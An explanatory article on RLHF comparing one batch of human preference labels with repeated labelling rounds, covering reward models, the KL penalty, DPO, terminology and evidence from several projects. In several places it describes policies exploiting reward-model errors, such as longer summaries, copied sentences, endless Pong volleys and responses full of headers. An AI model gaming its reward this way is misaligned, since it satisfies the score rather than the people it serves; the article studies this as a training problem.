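# One batch of preference labels or repeated rounds in training language models from human feedback

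## How preference training works and where the labels come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Each judgement is a preference label. Developers then adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones people chose. The method suits goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as a clear summary or a helpful answer, because a reader can often tell which of two texts is better without being able to define what makes it better.

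Each preference label applies to particular responses, which a model has to generate. A developer can collect all the labels at the start, using responses from the model before preference training. Alternatively, the developer can collect some labels, train the model on them, and then collect more labels on the trained model's responses, perhaps repeating this many times. Repeated rounds take more organisation, and it isn't obvious that they produce a better model for the same number of labels.

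Preference training began with simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained on human comparisons of one- to two-second video clips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) now divides the work that follows a model's initial training on bulk text into supervised fine-tuning (on example responses), preference fine-tuning (where preference labels are used), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (where a program can check whether an answer is right).

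### From supervised model to trained policy

After its initial training, a language model does little except continue text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Developers fix most of this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example responses, often written by people, and train the model to predict them piece by piece. The result is called the supervised model.

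From here on, we call the model being trained the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole response *y* to a prompt *x*, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy gives that response. At the start of preference training, the policy is identical to the supervised model.

The supervised model generates several responses to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ, and labellers compare them. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four responses shown together, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. OpenAI's InstructGPT team (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) had labellers rank between four and nine. People often disagree even when they are trying to apply the same standard. When Ziegler and his co-authors picked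 the best of four themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) compared summaries in pairs and measured 73% agreement among researchers and 77% between researchers and labellers.

No developer can afford a human verdict on every response that the policy will produce during training, so a reward model stands in. It is usually a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strength from pairwise contests. For two responses A and B to the same prompt:

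$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

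Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the human choice. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, the next adjustment brings the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is far better.

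This loss directly constrains the reward model's scores only for responses that someone compared. The model extrapolates to all other responses, and the fitting procedure doesn't show whether it does so accurately.

The last step trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The score alone makes a poor target. In one of their tests Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment, and they point out that maximising this reward without constraint would produce incoherent text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

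$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π_SFT is the supervised model and β is a number the developer chooses. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the supervised model to give some response. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23, and the response must score 0.23 higher to offset it. The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution has moved from the supervised model's.

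According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one type of response and keeps its responses from straying too far from those on which the reward model was fitted. In Ziegler's style tasks, where labellers judged only style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic by keeping the policy close to the original model.

The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the supervised model's probability for each response by e^(*r*/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). A response that scores one point above another therefore gains a factor of 2.7 in relative probability at β = 1, and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, a response can become common even if the supervised model would almost never have given it, and labellers reading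 that model's responses would almost never have seen it.

The same result underlies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed to avoid training a separate reward model. When the formula is rearranged, the score of a response equals β times the log-ratio of policy to supervised model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the log-ratio can replace the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer can fit the policy itself to the labels with the same loss as before. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy's log-ratios still rank the pair in the wrong order. Basic DPO also involves no new sampling, and the policy trains on the same labelled pairs throughout. Ideally those pairs come from the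 supervised model, but developers often want to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated such a dataset is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the data and the model the policy is compared with.

### Two loops

Sampling can happen in two places in this pipeline, and it is easy to run them together.

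The inner loop is the reinforcement-learning run. At each step, the policy responds to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the algorithm updates the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Late in a run, the policy may be training on responses quite unlike the supervised model's, and no person reads them. In a single-batch pipeline, the reward model stays frozen during the run, so every score rests on labels that people gave before the run began. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million sampled responses per run, with label sets ranging from 5,000 comparisons for style tasks to 60,000 for summarisation. Even with 60,000 labels, there were about 33 machine-scored responses for each human judgement.

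In the outer loop, developers sample responses from the current policy, ask labellers to compare them, refit the reward model with the new labels included, and train the policy again. One pass through this loop is a round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly describes a single iteration as labels on the supervised model's responses, a reward model and one policy optimisation, and its iterated version extends that sequence.

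Teams have run the outer loop at very different speeds. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained the agent, sent clips of its behaviour to people to compare, and refitted the reward model to all comparisons so far, all at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues did something similar with text. They fitted the reward model once before training and 19 more times during the run, each time with a fresh final layer and on every label collected up to then. They scheduled three quarters of the labels beyond the initial set to arrive by the halfway point.

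Later projects mostly worked in batches. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending a large batch of comparisons to labellers and retraining on the accumulated data. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes many iterations of reward learning and reinforcement learning, with labels on outputs from the best policy available at the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated the reward model and the policy roughly weekly, then gave labellers the new policy to work with. Projects prefer batches because updating a large language model takes a lot of computation, which makes it impractical to update after every labelled pair, as *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) notes.

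Most of these practices fit one of four designs.

| Design | Which responses the policy trains on | What supplies the score or verdict | When labels arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset with DPO | Stored responses from the supervised model or from other models | The labels themselves | Once, before training |
| Single batch with reinforcement learning | Fresh responses from the current policy | A frozen reward model, fitted to labels on the supervised model's responses | Once, before training |
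| Batched rounds | Fresh responses from the current policy | A reward model that developers refit between runs | Between runs, on the latest policy's responses |
| Continuous collection | Fresh responses from the current policy | A reward model that developers refit during the run | Throughout the run, on the current policy's responses |

Only batched rounds and continuous collection have an outer loop that collects new human labels. Reinforcement learning on a single batch of labels trains the policy on new responses, but the human labels stay fixed, as they do in DPO.

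Real projects are messier than the table shows. A project can run in rounds while much of its data comes from models that have little to do with the current policy. The batches that Stiennon and colleagues sent out mixed summaries from the current policy with summaries from the initial policy, human-written references and various baselines, and the team changed its procedures during the project. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta's Llama 2 project started from 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture as new labels arrived.

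Weekly deliveries of labels count as separate rounds only if the developer retrains between deliveries and has the labellers compare responses from the new model. Lambert, in his chapter on preference data, describes a typical contract with a labelling company as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the early weeks used for calibration. If the labellers compare responses from the same model for all six weeks, the developer has bought one batch in instalments. Lambert also reports that many newcomers avoid the expense of human labels altogether by using feedback from a language model or an off-the-shelf reward model. This makes new responses cheap to judge, but the model judging them stays the same.

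### What "online" and "on-policy" mean

Authors use "online" and "offline" to describe different loops, so readers can't tell from these terms alone whether a paper used one batch of preference labels or repeated rounds.

Ziegler and colleagues used "offline" and "online" to describe the outer loop. Their offline runs used labels only on responses from the original language model, and their online runs gathered labels throughout training. A year later Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping group at the same company, wrote that they had moved "entirely to the offline setting", meaning that they alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining. In the table's terms, "offline" meant a single batch in 2019 and batched rounds in 2020. Bai and colleagues then called their weekly rounds "iterated online" training, in contrast to training on a "static" dataset. *RLHF Deciphered*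 (2024) uses "Iterated-RLHF" and "Online-RLHF" as two names for repeated human labelling, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) combines them as "online iterative RLHF".

Since DPO became popular, many authors have used "online" for the inner loop instead. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) call an algorithm online if the policy trains on its own fresh responses. They add that the rewards for those responses come from a model fitted to the same preference dataset that the offline algorithm trains on. Neither algorithm uses new human judgements. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, likewise compares "offline DPO" with "online DPO", using one external reward model to score the responses for both.

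The two usages classify the ordinary pipeline, a single batch of preference labels followed by reinforcement learning, in opposite ways. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reserves "online RLHF" for settings where developers can collect more preference data, which makes the ordinary pipeline offline. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) counts the original form of RLHF as online because it trains on samples from the current policy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns that "batch" reinforcement learning is also ambiguous, since it can mean either learning from a fixed dataset or gathering new data one batch at a time.

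"On-policy" refers to where responses come from, but authors differ on how strictly to apply it. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) counts a response as on-policy only in the round in which the current policy produced it. If the developer reuses it a round later, it is off-policy. Lambert reports that people who buy preference data use the term more loosely, calling labels on-policy if the responses come from the current family of models. By that definition, labels on the supervised model's responses are on-policy for the training run that follows, however far the policy then moves from that model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, use the term for responses that the learner generated. They note that this differs from the distinction between online and offline, which in reinforcement learning usually depends on whether the learner keeps collecting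 new interactions.

"Online training beats offline training" can mean two separate things. It may mean that training on fresh responses under a fixed judge beats DPO on stored pairs, which is a claim about new responses. Or it may mean that repeated rounds beat a single batch, which involves new labels as well. Tang and colleagues report an advantage for online algorithms in the first comparison, so their result does not show whether another round of labelling is worth paying for.

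### The question at a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can pay for 30,000 labels. One plan collects all of them on responses from the supervised model. Another collects 10,000 on those responses, trains a policy, collects 10,000 on that policy's responses, trains again, and collects the last 10,000 on the second policy's responses. Both plans use reinforcement learning, so in both the policy trains on fresh responses throughout. The plans differ in which models' responses people judge, and therefore in what the reward model can learn. With the same number of labels, does it matter whether the later ones are on later models' responses?

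Published results often don't separate the effect of the responses' source from the effect of having more labels. A team that runs three rounds will naturally compare its third model with its first, but the third model has had three times as many labels. Another 20,000 labels on the supervised model's responses would probably have produced some of the same gain. To isolate the effect of the source, an experiment has to hold the number of labels constant, vary only which model's responses people label, and then have new judges compare the responses of the resulting policies.

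## The case for one batch of labels

A developer who uses all 30,000 labels on the supervised model's responses assumes that those labels will still be a good guide once the policy has changed. This is reasonable if the supervised model can already give most of the responses that matter, the KL penalty keeps the policy near that model, and the reward model stays accurate for some distance beyond the responses people labelled. Labels on the trained policy's responses would then mostly confirm scores that the reward model already gets right. Each round also takes time and engineering work, so the developer may do better to stop after the first.

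### Why the first batch might be enough

Preference training mostly changes how often a model gives responses that it could already give. The best possible policy only rescales the supervised model's probabilities, so it can't produce a response that had zero probability under the supervised model. Labellers therefore only need to judge responses that the supervised model can already give, and a big batch covers much of that range.

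In the InstructGPT project, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,207 training prompts, or between about 133,000 and 299,000 responses in total. If a single supervised model had written all of them and 1% had asked a clarifying question, labellers would have seen at least 1,300 such questions, probably enough for the reward model to learn whether people like them. But a habit that appears once in a million responses would probably be missing from the batch, even though training under a weak penalty could make it common.

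The penalty gives the developer some control over how far the policy moves. For two style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL divergence in advance, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive sentiment. They raised the penalty's weight, β, when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. On these tasks, labels on the original model's text alone worked about as well as labels gathered throughout training.

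The InstructGPT team found that human ratings were best with β around 0.01 or 0.02, and poor with either no penalty or β at 2. The best penalty was therefore light. At β = 0.02, a response that has become ten times as likely loses only about 0.05 points, so a modest gain in score can move the policy a long way.

There is better evidence that reward models generalise. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of the news pairs, about as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). It was also sensitive to small changes. When labellers made minimal edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference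 summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

These tests changed the topic or a detail of the text. Reinforcement learning changes the text less neutrally, because it favours responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. The same reward model was biased towards length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy can exploit such a bias by writing longer summaries. The reward model's training data also included summaries from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, so its accuracy doesn't show how well a reward model would do if trained only on labels for summaries from supervised models.

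The InstructGPT team tested whether their reward models generalised across labellers. The models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on which labellers are chosen, but it has little bearing on whether to collect labels in rounds, since both groups judged responses from the same pool.

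Labels on a trained policy's responses may also be less reliable. The 73% agreement among researchers on the summarisation project was for summaries from a supervised model. It fell to about 65% on pairs that a single trained policy had generated with high randomness. One likely reason is that the trained policy's summaries differ less in quality, which makes it harder to choose the better one. If so, each label in a second round gives the developer less information about which response is better, although the responses are more relevant.

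Diminishing returns are a good reason not to buy more labels, but they don't favour a single batch when the budget is fixed. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, the last 10,000 of 30,000 labels would add roughly 0.6 points, so a developer would give up very little by collecting them on a later policy's responses instead of the supervised model's.

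### What the InstructGPT sentence shows

The best-known precedent is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI noted that developers can repeat the labelling, reward-model and PPO steps continuously, collecting new comparisons on the best current policy, but wrote that in practice "most of our comparison data comes from our supervised policies", with some from PPO policies.

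Labellers preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the full-sized GPT-3. This success supports the case for a single batch, because the project relied mainly on early labels.

The demonstration set had 12,725 training prompts, the comparison set had 33,207, and the PPO set, which had no human labels, had 31,144. A ranking of *K* responses yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each comparison prompt supplied between 6 and 36 pairs, for a total of between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million. The number of independent judgements is much smaller because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.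 They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

None of this shows how much the PPO labels helped. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%. The appendices break the comparison prompts down by author, length, language and type of task, but not by which model wrote the responses. The team varied the KL coefficient, the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of pretraining text mixed into PPO, but reported no run that left out the labels on PPO responses. Even a small share could have mattered. If one prompt in ten had PPO responses, that would be about 3,300 rankings, and Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 labels for their style tasks.

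The sentence also has "policies" in the plural. The team trained supervised models in three sizes, and trained the supervised baselines separately from the models that PPO started from. The baselines went through the demonstrations 16 times, while the starting models for PPO went through them twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. In a strict single-batch pipeline, the labeled responses would come from the model where reinforcement learning began, but the responses from "our supervised policies" may have come from other models. This gives some support to a looser version of the single-batch view, in which responses from closely related models are good enough.

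InstructGPT did have an outer loop, in which OpenAI released a model and used the instructions people sent it to train later ones. About 80% of the comparison prompts and all of the PPO prompts came from customers, mainly those using earlier InstructGPT models that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations and released in beta in early 2021. Labellers had to write prompts themselves to train the first version, because users of the ordinary GPT-3 rarely sent it instructions. A developer who labels only once and has no earlier model in public use would be copying only part of what OpenAI did.

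### Mostly early labels in a project with later rounds

For their summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models, each on all the labels collected by then. They also listed which models had written the summaries in each group of comparisons, a breakdown that is missing for InstructGPT. The table adds up their counts. An optimised summary here is either one from a policy trained with PPO or the highest-scoring of several summaries sampled from a supervised model. The second method, best-of-*N*, approximates a lightly trained policy without training one.

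| Reward model generation | Comparisons in its training data | Comparisons with at least one optimised summary |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0 |
| Second | 41,914 | 4,192 (10%) |
| Third | 47,145 | 8,985 (19%) |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 24,059 (37%) |

In Stiennon and colleagues' final dataset, 63% of comparisons involved only human-written references and summaries from supervised models. They could therefore have written truthfully, as the InstructGPT team did, that most of their data came from supervised policies. But 86% of the 17,564 comparisons added for the last reward model included an optimised summary. We would expect most labels to be early ones in any project that starts with a large batch and then does several smaller rounds, so that majority doesn't show whether the later rounds were useful.

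Many of the early labels were also for summaries from older supervised models than the ones the final policies started from. About 17% of all comparisons used summaries from the first supervised model, which had 750 million parameters. The final policies, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, started from the fourth generation of supervised models. Only 4% of the comparisons were purely between summaries from that generation, or between those summaries and human references.

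The team didn't design this work to test rounds. They wrote that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. They also improved the training settings and cleaned the data between generations, so if a later generation's reward model was better, the source of its labels may not be the reason. They thought that a simpler, more systematic approach could probably replicate their results. Such an approach could use a single batch or a tidier series of rounds.

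### What rounds cost

Ziegler and colleagues tried continuous collection, the most demanding form of repeated labelling, and reported that the engineering went badly. Data collection, reward-model training and reinforcement learning ran together as one distributed system, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. Training paused whenever labels fell behind schedule, and they aimed to keep at least 1,000 requests open with the labelling company at all times.

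Problems were also hard to diagnose, because the researchers couldn't easily change one part of the system at a time. They often had to switch to an offline setup, for example by training a reward model on its own, fix the problem there, and then return to the full system until something else broke.

Quality control was the third difficulty. The labelling company, Scale AI, had to adapt its checks because labels went into training soon after they arrived. By the time it identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels. Drops in quality often went unnoticed until a training run had finished.

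The summarisation policies trained on 60,000 labels learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers strongly preferred the results to human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that some labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy, and partly blamed continuous collection for their own failure to notice and penalise this.

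After this experience, Ziegler and colleagues proposed switching to batched rounds rather than labelling only once. With batches, each part can run and fail separately, and the labelling company has time to check its work. Ziegler and colleagues cited an earlier dialogue study, which found in simulation that batches worked about as well as continuous collection. They also wrote that online collection had been necessary for their best summarisation results.

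Each batched round still adds a training run and a delay, and the labellers need other work while they wait. Their standards can also drift over a long project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues put comparisons between supervised summaries and human references into most batches, and found that how often labellers preferred each stayed roughly constant. The InstructGPT team changed their labelling instructions during the project, so early and late labels followed slightly different rules. A single quick batch avoids both problems, but the developer loses the chance to correct the instructions after seeing what the first labels produced, which would be useful in cases like the copying summaries.

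Another round of preference training adds relatively little computation for a company that trains its own base models. The InstructGPT team reported that the PPO run for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second). GPT-3's initial training took 3,640, so another PPO run would have added less than 2% to that figure. But preference training may be most of the computing that a group pays for if it starts from someone else's base model. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for one reinforcement-learning run on their 6.7-billion-parameter model.

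They reduced the training needed in the intermediate rounds, though. Many of their later comparisons used best-of-*N* summaries, which need no policy training. All the PPO policies they list from before the final stage had 1.3 billion parameters. The larger model appears in that list only once, trained against the last reward model. A developer can do the exploratory rounds on a small model and train the large one at the end, if the two make similar mistakes.

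At a fixed label budget, the labels cost the same under either plan, but repeated rounds take longer and require more training and management. A developer with a launch date may reasonably decide that a small improvement isn't worth another few weeks.

### Recipes that sample once

Several recent projects have used a single round of labelling and training, usually with DPO and with a language model instead of human labellers. They differ a good deal in whose responses they use.

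One of them, *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), stays close to the single-batch design. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent, a language model that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. They first fine-tuned it on 33,000 trajectories generated with the help of proprietary models. A trajectory is a full record of an agent's reasoning, searches and answer. The fine-tuned model then produced several trajectories for each task, and a stronger language model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The researchers paired each of the two best with each of the two worst, making up to four pairs per task, and kept a pair only if the preferred trajectory scored higher. This left about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

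DPO raised the agent's scores on all six benchmarks. The score on GAIA, a test of general assistants, rose from 47.6 to 51.5, and the score on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search problems in Chinese, rose from 24.2 to 26.6. The smallest gain was 1 point. The supervised model had already reached more than 80% of the final score on every benchmark. This fits the idea that the model learns most of its useful behaviour before preference training, although benchmark scores measure that behaviour only roughly.

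Cost was the main motive. When Zhou and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on fresh trajectories, 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. For an agent that runs searches, generating a new response is expensive even before anyone judges it. The team reports zero search cost for its own training, which presumably excludes the searches made while generating the trajectories.

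The results are closer than their paper's subtitle, "Online Reinforcement Learning Is Not All You Need for Deep Research Agents", suggests. WebExplorer-8B, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, scored higher than OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks, including 31.8 against 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH. The two agents also had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone. "Online" here refers to the inner loop. The main results have no version of OffSeeker trained on a second set of pairs sampled after DPO, so they show that one batch was useful but not whether another would have been.

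Other one-pass recipes take their pairs from different models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the preference data behind Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models built on Llama 3. Its developers gathered responses to 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored the responses for about $10,000, and the developers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. They then trained the supervised model on these pairs with DPO.

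Geng and colleagues replaced this with a much cheaper method. They took the 8-billion-parameter supervised model from Tülu 3 and the same prompts, but generated every preferred response with a single small model, such as the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and every rejected response with the next size down, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They assumed that the larger model's response was better, which is often but not always true, without having anyone judge the pairs. The trained model matched Tülu 3's average performance on 11 benchmarks, even though the small models were no stronger than the model learning from them.

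Their explanation, the delta learning hypothesis, is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it can already write. In one test, they removed the responses of stronger models from a public preference dataset. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining preferred responses lowered its average score across eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, because it was learning to imitate worse text. Training the original model on the remaining pairs with DPO instead raised its average to 64.5. In another test, DPO taught the same model to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model in the same family, which raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the preference reversed lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2.

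The recipes compare as follows.

| Recipe | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | What decides the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker | Its own supervised model | Its own supervised model | Scores from a stronger language model |
| Tülu 3, as Geng and colleagues describe it | A pool that includes large outside models | The same pool | Scores from GPT-4o |
| Delta learning, full recipe | A small outside model | A smaller outside model | Model size |
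| Delta learning, test with its own responses | The model being trained | A smaller outside model | Model size |

Only OffSeeker draws both responses in every pair from the supervised model it goes on to train. The argument at the start of this section depends on the labelled responses being close to the policy's own. The delta learning results support a single batch for a different reason. If pairs from unrelated small models work just as well, closeness may matter less than people assume, and a new batch from the latest policy may matter less too.

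Both sides of the headline comparison used fixed datasets, so matching Tülu 3 doesn't show how either recipe would compare with repeated rounds. The benchmarks also mostly test knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, and people's preferences about tone, length or tact may not extrapolate as well from one pair of models to another.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows what can go wrong. Geng and colleagues started with a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headers per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headers lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. Training the model with DPO to prefer those responses to ones with two headers raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a header.

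This was a success for the researchers, because they had defined more headers as better. But if the preferences had come from readers who found three headers slightly clearer than two, the labels would have been accurate and the trained model would still have been unusable. Nobody labelling the first batch would have seen a response with 81 headers, but labellers in a second round would have seen almost nothing else and could have rejected them.

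## The case for repeated rounds

In the header example, accurate labels on ordinary responses produced a policy that nobody would want to use. People who favour repeated rounds think something like this normally happens when a policy trains against a first batch of labels, although the damage is usually harder to spot.

Supporters of repeated rounds argue that a reward model trained on the first batch of labels is fairly accurate on responses like those in the batch. It scores some other responses too high and some too low, and nobody knows which. Reinforcement learning trains the policy toward high scores whether or not they are right, so overrated responses become more common and underrated ones rarer. The scores of the policy's responses therefore become less accurate during the run, even though the reward model doesn't change.

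More labels on the supervised model's responses would do little to fix this, because that model hardly ever gives such responses. Labels on the trained policy's responses address the problem directly, because training has already led the policy to the reward model's mistakes. Labellers only need to read what the policy now writes and mark down the bad responses. After developers refit the reward model, the next policy may exploit different mistakes, so one extra round may not be enough.

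Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) argues that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without labels on the latest model's responses, so developers should collect those labels before training the next model.

### Agents that started untrained

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 by removing parts of their system one at a time. They normally collected labels throughout training. On simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent, and they collected the rest at a decreasing rate as training went on. On Atari games, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons came from the untrained agent. In the altered version, they collected every comparison at the beginning.

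A program generated the labels in this test by marking as better whichever of two clips had earned more of the task's true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes. The researchers averaged results over five runs for robotics and three for Atari. Each robotics run used 700 labels, and each Atari run used 5,500 (5,000 in the version with early labels only). The versions being compared therefore had nearly equal label budgets, and neither careless labelling nor a shortage of labels can explain much of the difference.

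The agents with only early labels did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a reward model fitted at the start captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so clips of its play, each less than two seconds long, would show many lost points and very few winning shots. A reward model could learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but almost nothing about winning.

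Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback in general needs to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". That is a broad conclusion to draw from agents that started with random behaviour. The equivalent experiment with text would train a reward model on labels for random strings of characters and then use it to score essays. A supervised language model can already write a decent summary or answer before preference labelling begins, so the first batch contains good responses as well as bad ones. Developers can also use a KL penalty to keep the policy near the supervised model, which would have made no sense for an agent that started at random.

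The reply is good, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. The Pong agents failed because something important was almost absent from the first batch, and this can happen to a competent model too. A supervised model might write good short answers but almost never a good long one, so labellers would teach the reward model little about what separates good long answers from bad ones. On text, early labels were enough for Ziegler's style tasks but not for his team's best summaries.

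### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues worried more specifically that their reward models became less reliable as scores rose. To measure this, they split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against one and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Since both halves contained the same kinds of responses, the two reward models probably shared some errors that the test couldn't detect.

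Bai and colleagues also found that the reward models were less accurate at choosing between two responses when both had high scores. They give several possible reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, their scores tend to be close together, and the training data contained few of them. New labels can fix only the last of these, which Bai and colleagues thought was the main cause. They reasoned that a policy trained to maximise the score would produce the high-scoring responses that were missing.

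They first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons between responses from an initial model with 52 billion parameters. The next 52,000 were mostly between best-of-*N* responses, usually the best of 16. Then, in rounds they called "online", they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers chat with it, choosing the better of two responses at each turn. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, fitted new reward models to the whole set, and trained a new policy instead of continuing with the last one. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks, which produced another 22,000 comparisons, or 19% of the helpfulness total. They also collected 44,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses, but none of those came from the online rounds.

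Teams differ on how much weight to give old labels. Bai and colleagues kept all of theirs, and in their online training experiment they used equal shares from each of the three stages. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues had trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence when the agent's behaviour changed. A small new batch may have little effect if developers keep every old label. But if they drop the old labels, the reward model may stop penalising the early policies' mistakes, and a later policy could return to them.

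Anthropic gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.001, so even a divergence of 100 nats would have reduced the reward by only 0.1 points, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. A developer with a single batch tries to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, but Anthropic let the policy move and then collected labels on its new outputs. This difference may partly explain why teams disagree about the value of later labels, since a policy that stays close to the supervised model needs them less.

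Bai and colleagues worried that each round might make the next one less informative. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so crowdworkers comparing two responses from a single trained policy would see a narrow range of behaviour. To reduce this problem, they put several policies from different rounds, and from different points within a training run, into the labelling interface at once, which also let them compare the policies. Even though the project was committed to repeated rounds, it therefore accepted many labels on earlier policies' responses in exchange for more variety.

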